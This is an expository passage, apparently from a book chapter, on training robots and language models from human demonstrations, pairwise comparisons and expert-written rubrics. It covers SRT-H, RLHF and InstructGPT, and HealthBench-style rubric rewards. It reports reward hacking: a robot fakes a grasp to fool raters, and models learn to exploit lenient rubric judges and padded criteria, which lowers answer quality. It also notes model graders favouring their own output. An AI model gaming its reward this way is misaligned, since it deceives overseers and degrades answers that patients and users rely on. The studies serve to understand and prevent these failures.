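Hansen and colleagues list the images and the positions and angles of the arms, but no measurement of force or touch. Two pulls on the gallbladder can look almost the same even when one is much harder. The data does include both the position the demonstrator asked for and the position the instrument reached. A gap between them may be a sign that tissue was resisting, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the force. The rehearsals make the problem worse because the scissors never close and so meet no resistance.

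The recordings also omit the reason for a movement. After each clip, the demonstrator relaxed the pull on the gallbladder to avoid damaging the tissue. The instrument also returned to a standard starting position, partly for reloading and partly to keep the recordings uniform. Behaviour cloning gives the policy no way to tell that the first movement protects the patient and the second is mostly a convenience. If the tissue were unusually fragile, a surgeon who knew the reason might let go sooner, while the policy could only repeat the usual timing.

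The researchers excluded about 10% of the gallbladders because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the bile duct. They also exposed the tubes by hand before recording anything. The demonstrations contain no cases where the tubes are hard to tell apart, which is probably when a surgeon's judgement matters most.

### When demonstrators have different styles

People can perform the same task well in different ways, and behaviour cloning can turn two good demonstrations into one bad movement. Suppose one person steers 10 mm to the left of an obstacle and another steers 10 mm to the right. A policy that minimises the average squared distance from the demonstrations will steer straight into the obstacle, because that gives an average of 100, whereas copying either person exactly gives an average of 200 (0 for one demonstration and 400 for the other). A policy that learns a spread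 of possible movements, the equivalent of a soft label, can avoid this.

SRT-H's data largely avoids the problem, because one person supplied 17,195 of the 18,343 demonstrations, or 94%. As a result, the robot may have learned that person's habits along with the skill. The data also provides very little evidence of how much demonstrators differ. The second demonstrator's normal demonstrations averaged 4.8 seconds and the first's averaged 3.9, but the second worked on only three gallbladders, so the tissue or the mix of tasks could explain the gap.

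Researchers sometimes remove differences in style on purpose. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot and several human assistants worked with the same surgeon so that variation in surgical technique would not affect the comparison. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it also makes one person's way of working the standard, as with the single radiologist in the mammography pilot.

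### More demonstrations or better ones

Evidence on whether robots need more demonstrations or better ones is still thin. *Turning Failures into Training Data Expert Intervention for VLA Fine-tuning*, a forum post that links to software from the robot maker ROBOTIS, describes a robot that succeeded 62% of the time after training on 150 recorded attempts. Its success rate rose to 93% after the developers added 100 recordings in which an expert had stepped in to correct it. The post concludes that teaching recovery is far more efficient than collecting more successful runs. That fits the theory, but the robot also had two-thirds more data, so a fair test would compare it with a robot trained on 100 extra ordinary runs instead.

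A robot may not always need separate demonstrations of how to recover when something goes wrong. *SurgeCount* (2026) describes a two-armed robot for counting surgical sponges that recovers by letting go and returning to try again, combining movements it already learned for normal work. A person wrote down which orders of steps are allowed and what to check after each step. The developers thus replaced some of the demonstrations with written rules, much as a knowledge engineer would have done. This should work best when letting go and starting again is safe, which it often isn't in surgery.

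Better equipment can also change who gives the demonstrations. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a surgeon operated on a live rabbit with hand-held instruments that carried sensors, so nobody had to learn to demonstrate through a robot. A policy trained on such demonstrations controlled a robot that removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. The surgeon did not touch the instruments between the approach and the final cut, which took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it touched any tissue. Operating on live animals goes beyond SRT-H's test on dead tissue, although the task was much shorter.

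Other groups are trying to collect far more data. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled a large dataset for medical robots in *Open-H-Embodiment*, and *SurgVIL* (2026) uses openly available videos of operations. Such videos are found judgement, because the surgeons made the movements to treat patients. But Hansen and colleagues point out that ordinary surgical videos lack the record of instrument positions that a robot needs. Developers have to estimate the movements from the images, which introduces errors.

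More data of the same kind may not be enough for harder skills. *SutureBot* (2025) notes that SRT-H's tasks need less dexterity than stitching, and that no system could yet do the whole stitching process on its own.

### Filming people at work

Outside surgery, companies now collect demonstrations from people who never operate a robot. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports that the startup Memories.ai launched a platform where gig workers film physical tasks from their own point of view. The company says three leading AI labs are among its customers. Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, reports that robotics companies in China are recruiting large numbers of people to record their movements with sensors and head-mounted cameras.

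These recordings are cheaper than SRT-H's and much more varied. They also contain real slips and recoveries, which SRT-H's demonstrators had to stage. But a robot with a two-fingered gripper will fail in different ways from a person. The developer must also translate hand movements into robot movements, and a camera does not record how firmly the hand grips. More filming will not help with a task that nobody can demonstrate, though people may still be able to compare a robot's attempts at it.

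The workers may not know they are demonstrating anything. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, India, where men hand out cameras and smart glasses to the staff. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons there, had worn a camera three times before an NPR reporter told her the recordings were for training robots. After ten years at the factory, she presumably knows a good deal about the job that a video does not show, but she had no reason to point any of it out.

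## Choosing the better of two: a simulated backflip learned from comparisons

Hopper is a simulated robot made of little more than one jointed leg. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for it, because no person is built like that, and it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip. But almost anyone can watch two short clips of its attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught Hopper to do backflips from choices like these. Other researchers had already trained simpler systems on comparisons. The 2017 work reduced the amount of human feedback required enough to make the method practical for deep neural networks, and developers later used it to train chatbots.

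### Nine hundred choices

Hopper learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out, receives a number called a reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but somebody has to invent one for a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, includes a reward formula that took the team two hours to write. It multiplies backward rotation by a factor that includes the robot's height. Hopper did learn to flip from this formula, but the team thought that flip much less elegant than the one Hopper learned from people's choices.

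Learning from choices works as a loop:

1. The robot starts by moving at random, and the system cuts its movements into clips of one to two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. They can also answer "tie" or "can't tell".
3. A reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to score behaviour, learns to give the preferred clips higher scores.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the robot's behaviour to raise those scores.
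5. The new behaviour supplies new clips for the person to compare.

These steps all run at the same time, so the robot keeps practising while the person answers. The system records a tie as a soft label of 50% for each clip and discards any pair the person marks "can't tell".

Learning the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, or at most four seconds per comparison on average. The Hopper robot trained for about 70 hours of simulated time. At one bit per choice, all the human feedback would fit in about 113 bytes, roughly the size of a short sentence.

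The researchers answered the backflip comparisons themselves. For the standard robot tasks and Atari games in the same paper, they hired contractors and gave them written rules. In Hopper's standard task, for example, the better clip was the one where the robot moved further to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. Those experiments therefore tested whether the method could recover a goal that somebody had already put into words. The method mostly succeeded. In the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the real reward, though results on the games were more mixed. Only the backflip and two other new behaviours had goals without a ready-made reward, and the evidence for those is mainly videos.

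Training on the contractors' judgements sometimes worked better than training on the official reward. In the driving game Enduro, they gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, and the program outperformed one trained on the game's own score. But in Qbert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

The method also depends on collecting new comparisons as the behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the beginning, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. DAgger, the method for correcting robots that learn from demonstrations, is based on the same idea that people have to judge the situations the learner gets into.

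### Turning choices into scores

The reward model has to produce a number for each clip, but the data contains only choices. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If clip A has the score R(A) and clip B has the score R(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If the two clips have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. If it is higher by 2, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.135), or 88%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

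Training uses the logarithmic error measure. If A's score is 1 higher than B's and the person picks A, the error is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person picks B, the error is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

The formula assumes that differences in score add up. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, each pair differs by 1. A and C then differ by 2, so people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real preferences may not fit this pattern. Someone might prefer A to B for its height, B to C for its landing and C to A for its rotation, and no set of scores can represent all three preferences.

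People also press the wrong button now and then, however obvious the answer. Under the plain formula, a score difference of 6 means that a person should pick the worse clip only about once in 400 times, so a single slip produces an error of 6.0 and can distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time:

P = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.1 × 0.5

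No prediction can now go above 95%, and the same slip produces an error of about 3.0.

To decide which clips to show, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. The system considered ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the three models' predictions differed most. This was meant to spare people from judging pairs whose outcome the models could already predict. On some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random, possibly because the predictions also differ on clips that are odd or confusing, and people's judgements of those do little to improve the models.

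### Comparisons or scores?

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had worked out how to build a scale from comparisons 90 years earlier, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same sample of handwriting looks better to the same person on some occasions than on others. These fluctuations reverse the order of two samples more often when the samples are close in quality. The proportion of times that one sample beats the other therefore shows how far apart they are. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve to relate this proportion to the distance between the samples.

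One of Thurstone's remarks helps explain why comparing might be easier than scoring, though he did not argue that it is. He noted that someone in a generous mood will think better of both samples. Suppose a rater gives A 5 and B 4 on Monday, then 7 and 6 on a more generous Tuesday. Tuesday's score for B is higher than Monday's for A, but A wins the comparison on both days. Thurstone also noted that an unusually fine sample can instead make the one beside it look worse and so exaggerate the difference.

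Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the robots. They also tested both kinds of data with a computer giving perfect answers in place of a person. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither form was consistently better on the games. The advantage on the robot tasks probably arose because the true rewards varied greatly in size, which made them hard to predict. Human inconsistency cannot explain it, because the computer gave all the answers.

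Evidence from other fields is more mixed. *SoliReward* (2025), on models that generate video, notes that people forced to choose between two similar clips break ties arbitrarily, which adds noise. But scores can be worse. In one set of video ratings it cites, kappa was below 0.1, so the raters agreed little more than they would have by chance. It also cites a project that broke the judgement into yes-or-no questions and got about 89% agreement, although raw agreement can overstate reliability because it includes agreement by chance.

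### What a choice leaves out

A choice does not record how strong the preference was, so the gap between two scores depends on how reliably people choose one clip over the other. If everyone finds A very slightly better, the gap will be large. If half the raters love A and hate B, and the other half feel the reverse, the gap will be zero, and the single reward will match nobody's preferences. Thurstone saw this difficulty too, and thought it safe to combine the judgements of a group only if it was not "split in some curious way".

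A comparison also doesn't record why the person chose one clip over the other. A person may prefer a clip because the backflip is higher, while the reward model may learn to reward something else that happened in it. Only further comparisons, using clips in which the two features don't occur together, can correct the mistake.

A choice also doesn't show whether either option was good. The record looks the same whether the person compared two failed flips or two excellent ones. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predicted choices, and the scale has no natural zero separating good from bad.

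### A grasp that only looked like one

Sometimes people misjudge what a clip shows, and more comparisons will not help. OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its empty hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. People could not judge depth well enough to tell the difference, so they preferred these clips.

The reward model correctly learned what people had rewarded, which was the appearance of a grasp, and training led to an easy way of producing that appearance. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score used in training while getting worse at what the score was meant to measure. The endless rallies in Pong happened instead because the reward model had failed to learn part of the true reward.

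Averaging more raters' judgements would not have corrected the false grasp, since everyone watching from that angle would have made the same mistake. The team instead added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. That fixed the problem, but only after somebody had noticed it. It is hard to give raters a similar aid for spotting a chatbot's reply that sounds right but is wrong.

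### From backflips to chatbots

Researchers soon applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose the best of four pieces of text. They often disagreed, even when they understood the task similarly and tried to be consistent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairs of summaries.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used comparisons to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that was better at doing what people asked. About 40 contractors first wrote good replies for the model to imitate, then ranked batches of four to nine of the model's replies. Each ranking supplied up to 36 comparisons, because nine replies form 36 pairs. The developers trained a reward model on these comparisons to score replies, then used reinforcement learning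 to train the language model to write replies that scored well. They subtracted a penalty when the model strayed too far from its earlier behaviour, which made flaws in the reward model harder to exploit. They also had to choose a zero for the scores, and set it at the average score of the contractors' own replies.

Raters preferred the replies of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The people making such comparisons agreed with each other only moderately.

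| Who compared what | How often two people agreed |
|---|---|
| Hired raters, summaries | 72% |
| Researchers, hardest pairs of summaries | about 65% |
| Researchers, easiest pairs of summaries | about 80% |
| Researchers, summaries they had discussed | about 95% |
| Raters who trained InstructGPT | 72.6% |
| Separate raters who supplied no training data | 77.3% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. The rise to 95% after discussion suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had overlooked something, although colleagues may also give way to one another. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common answer from three raters also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%. Ouyang and colleagues mostly used only one rater per comparison.

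Their reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other raters 69.6% of the time. Whether that is good depends on which pairs the raters disagreed on. If they disagreed only on toss-ups, a perfect model would match a rater 72.6% of the time, so these models were close to the limit. If every pair was equally difficult, each rater would pick the more popular reply about 84% of the time, and a perfect model could match that (two raters would then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or roughly 0.73). With only one answer per pair, it is impossible to tell which case applies.

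InstructGPT also shows a problem with comparisons that leave out the reason for a choice. The model tended to hedge, even on questions such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came from their instructions to raters, which said to reward replies that admitted uncertainty. The reward model seems to have learned to favour hedging whether or not the question called for it.

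### How steady are people's choices?

Some of this disagreement may come from people who would not give the same answer twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They picked the same side 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called a reply "much better", and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and because a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, outright reversals may have been rarer. Still, the researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use when testing their models.

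Forcing people to choose may make a lot of indifference look like disagreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave exactly the same answer 44% of the time and directly opposite answers only 10% of the time.

Asking people for their reasons may help less than one would hope. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot replies and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, but praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate when it was shown instead.

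The experiment shows that an explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of why someone chose a reply. The original choice may still have had a sound basis, since a person can have a sound preference and forget which text it was for. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that many raters' answers are not preferences, but their evidence comes from ratings on a scale.

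Bad comparisons can also be hard to detect once a reward model has learned from them. Wu reversed some of the comparisons in a public dataset and trained reward models on it. Reversing between a sixth and a third of them, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies, but changed the share of pairs the models ranked correctly much less.

This follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose people prefer A to B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. If one answer in five is reversed at random, A wins 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1. The gap has halved, but A is still ahead, so a test that only checks the order would not detect the errors.

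Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. A reward model trained on the original data rated the picks lower as more comparisons were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more harm than reversing the 30% with the widest gaps. People are also least consistent on close pairs, but someone guessing would get only about half of them wrong, so reversing them all was harsher than ordinary noise.

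### Comparisons in current models

Developers of leading models still use comparisons, but they publish little about how many they use or who makes them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning but does not specify whether people or models supplied it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data made by experienced professionals but not preference data. The summary is brief and general, so the omission is not evidence that OpenAI has stopped using preference data.

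Models can now make some of the comparisons themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that language models were more reliable than human raters at comparing answers to maths and coding problems, where one answer is often plainly wrong. They do less well when the question is what a particular person wants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared replies to their own past questions, and some of the replies drew on personal information about them. A language model asked to pick the better reply matched their clear preferences 59.6% of the time, while a reward model trained on such choices matched them 72.8% of the time. The language model picked personalised replies much more often than the users did.

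*Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports that when its developers mixed comparisons reflecting opposite preferences, the reward models tended to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Writing down what counted as better for each pair partly prevented this, because it supplied some of the reason that a bare choice leaves out.

Some researchers now use comparisons to produce those written reasons automatically. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a reply, and another model uses it to score two replies separately. The first model is rewarded when the reply people preferred scores higher. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to long research reports. Rubrics from models trained on human comparisons identified the preferred report about 65% of the time, compared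 with about 61% for rubrics from models trained on a model judge's signal.

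## Written criteria for professional work: expert rubrics as rewards

A program can test whether code runs or a sum is right, and developers use such tests as rewards in reinforcement learning. Legal memos and care plans have no such test. Lawyers and doctors can judge them, but a model in training writes far more drafts than they could read. Developers therefore pay professionals to list what a good answer should contain, and a language model checks each draft against the list.

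A rubric is a list of written criteria for judging an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to educational testing. Most of the criteria are about whether an answer does one particular thing, such as telling the patient to see a doctor, which is easier to check consistently than whether the answer is good.

### Who writes the criteria

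HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known collection of expert criteria. It contains 5,000 medical conversations, and physicians wrote criteria for judging the reply to each. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these criteria to grade Google's AI search summaries on 3,474 questions. A typical question had 12 criteria and the longest list had 48. About 70% of the criteria described something to include and the rest something to avoid. Other collections cover more professions. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on PRBench, which has 1,100 tasks written by experts in finance and law, and on a set of 400 tasks from five professional fields.

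OpenAI's recruitment for another test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of who does this kind of work. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on something a professional had produced at work. Contributors needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Contributors' former employers include Goldman Sachs and BBC News.

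Professionals at this level are too expensive to grade every draft. In GDPval, experts took more than an hour to compare the submissions for one task. A typical experiment in rubric training uses 20,000 medical questions and 16 drafts of each answer, which makes 320,000 drafts per pass through the questions. Medical answers are much shorter than GDPval's reports and spreadsheets, but even at five minutes a draft, reading them all would take one person about 13 years. A criterion has to be written only once, and a model can then apply it to every draft.

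Researchers can sometimes derive criteria from experts' explanations of their grades instead of asking experts to write the criteria themselves. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to reword search queries. The team asked experts to grade about 100 reworded queries and explain each grade. This draws out knowledge through particular cases, as the better interview methods for expert systems did. The team condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the new query kept the names and numbers in the original. Before any training, they checked that a model judge using these criteria ranked good and bad queries as the experts had. The trained model was up to 6% better at getting the answer into the first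 three search results than one trained on an all-or-nothing reward. But the training questions came from a general-knowledge collection, so the experiment does not show that the method captures financial expertise.

### How a list becomes a reward

Training on a rubric repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. A model judge reads each answer and decides, yes or no, whether it meets each criterion.
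3. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average.

The third step is a weighted share:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They word each mistake as something to avoid, and an answer that avoids it earns 0.9. HealthBench uses weights from −10 to +10, and an answer loses points for doing something harmful.

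Suppose someone writes "My baby has a fever", and the rubric has the four criteria below. One answer is short, and the other is long and full of general advice but never mentions that a fever can be an emergency in a very young baby.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor urgently | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Asks how old the baby is | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
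| Lists signs of dehydration | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests frequent feeds | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 1.7 / 2.7 = 0.63 | 1.7 / 2.7 = 0.63 |

The scores are equal, although the long answer leaves out the most important advice. Almost any answer can meet the third criterion by including a standard list of symptoms, even if the rest is bad.

Giving credit for each criterion does have an advantage when a model usually fails. Bansal and colleagues point out that if a model succeeds at a task one time in ten and the reward is all or nothing, the chance that eight answers all fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%. All eight then score zero, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from them. If each criterion earns credit, the eight answers will usually get different scores, so the model can learn from the best of them even when all eight fail.

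### What rubric training gained

Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. Other language models used a reference answer to each question to write most of the rubrics, which had 7 to 20 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, judged the trained models' answers.

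Rubric training improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, compared with training on a single mark from 1 to 10 that the same judge gave without a rubric. In the best version of rubric training, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up weights. A generic rubric, with the same criteria for every question, did worse because it missed what mattered in each case.

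The 31% gain may be overstated because GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing. If the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, its test score would have risen too. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have correct answers.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare physicians' criteria with a model's.

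| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points to the score. Giving it a rubric written from a reference answer added about 12. The model's criteria did as well as the physicians' only when the model wrote them from a reference answer, which Gunjal and colleagues treat as a stand-in for expert guidance. Expert judgement may therefore still have been necessary, even though the experts did not write the criteria.

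### How often professionals agree

Professionals sometimes disagree about whether an answer meets a written criterion. HealthBench checks this with 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts from physicians on 29,511 replies. The physicians used 34 "consensus criteria", which apply across many conversations. One is whether the reply clearly states that the user needs emergency care.

Researchers usually report agreement on rubrics as macro-F1, the average of one score for how well two graders match on "met" and another for how well they match on "not met". Like kappa, this prevents a common answer from hiding disagreement about a rare one. If a physician marks 90% of criteria as met, a grader who always says "met" will agree 90% of the time but get a macro-F1 of only 47 out of 100. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that three strong language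 models scored between 79 and 81 against medical and science experts, and they describe this as within the range of agreement between human experts on HealthBench and PRBench.

It is not clear why physicians disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) could not explain 81.8% of the variation by the physician grading or the criterion applied. Some of the remainder may be noise, and some may reflect stable differences between physicians over particular cases. The two cannot be separated because no physician graded the same case twice.

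In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of Chinese physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, graded the same 5,750 replies. Their agreement was substantial but uneven. Difficult cases were often replies that were broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or who should not take a drug. The physicians had to decide whether an implied point counted, and a written criterion often does not settle that.

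In GDPval, experts judged whole pieces of work without a rubric. For 220 of the tasks, they compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, while an automated grader built on OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with an expert 66% of the time. Both figures overstate agreement, because a tie counts as half an agreement with a win or a loss. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

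The experts may have disagreed partly because they considered layout, style and relevance as well as correctness. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, and graders thought that 89% of the instructions were specific enough, so agreement may be lower on work that is harder to describe. The automated grader matched the experts less well on work from OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own output.

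As with the raters who trained InstructGPT, 71% is not a strict limit on a grader's accuracy, but many of the grader's disagreements with any one expert will come from that expert's own views.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Training on a rubric can go wrong when the judge accepts answers that do not meet the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, measured this by training the same small model with different judges. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models from different companies rechecked the answers but did not influence the training.

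At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to accept and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The model's HealthBench score peaked early and then fell with the weak judge, but kept rising with the strong one.

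On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly accepted criteria about twice as often as the strong one (10.3% against 4.8%). Over all the training runs, the weak judge wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as the strong one. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge accepts, so a mistake that is uncommon at first becomes more common as the model learns to trigger it. A developer who tests a judge only before training will therefore underestimate how many mistakes it makes during training.

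Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 false credits by cause. The three main causes were about equally common:

- **Half-met criteria (36%).** The criterion asks for two things, such as a dose and a daily maximum, and the answer gives one.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge fills in a point that the answer only implies or does not fully support.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer is on the right topic but does not make the required point.

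The mix was nearly the same for both judges. Most of the cases involving unstated content were probably clear-cut, since a credit counted as false only if all three panel members rejected it. Some may still be open to interpretation, because the Chinese physicians also had trouble with implied points.

### When the criteria leave something out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a bad answer if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

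The panel also scored the answers without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The criteria help explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it could be misleading or long-winded.

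The reversal is less clear-cut than it appears from the two percentages. The judges without the rubric were still told to score conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and mark down a long list that got several things wrong. In effect, they had a second, shorter rubric that covered what the first one missed. The result shows that training had made the answers worse in those respects, but no physician decided which answers would serve patients better.

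*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal using criteria written by physicians. It measured coverage, the share of points earned on HealthBench's criteria specific to each conversation, and appropriateness, the score on the consensus criteria. Rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The judge was the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

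The study attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria, because an answer can then make up for a missing decision with easy extras, as the long answer in the example above did. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording alone changed it.

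Both studies trained on RubricHub, a collection of criteria written by language models. Physicians' criteria might be harder to exploit, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written criteria still rewarded including something. The damage also depends on the task. When two model judges compared answers without a rubric, they strongly preferred the untrained model in medicine but nearly always preferred the trained one in creative and other writing.

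### Changing how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes protocol-level rubrics, named after the step-by-step protocols that doctors follow. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the credit if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care.

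In the fever example, the first two criteria could form one group and the last two another. The short answer would still score 1.7 / 2.7 = 0.63, but the long answer would lose all credit for the first group and fall to 1.0 / 2.7 = 0.37.

The study tested this and several alternatives on a small model, Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
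| Criteria added up, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the fall in appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria recovered only about a third of the loss, but that is still good evidence that adding them up does harm. Answers can still earn points by covering more groups, and the protocol-level model's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Judges who compared the two models' answers without a rubric disagreed about which were better.

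The overall mark is much simpler than the protocol-level groups and performed equally well in medicine. It was also the best method in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. In science, though, it recovered much less than the protocol-level groups.

The same model did better still when it was trained to copy sample answers released with RubricHub, without any rubric reward, though the paper gives this comparison little attention. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score was about as high as with protocol-level rubrics, but it lost almost six points on a multiple-choice medical exam. Copying expert answers had produced the lowest score in Gunjal and colleagues' table, so the quality or style of the sample answers probably matters a great deal.

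### Making the reward harder to exploit

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the criteria unchanged but ignore a random selection of them, usually 30% to 50%, at each training step. They score all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then raises the score only when that criterion is in use.

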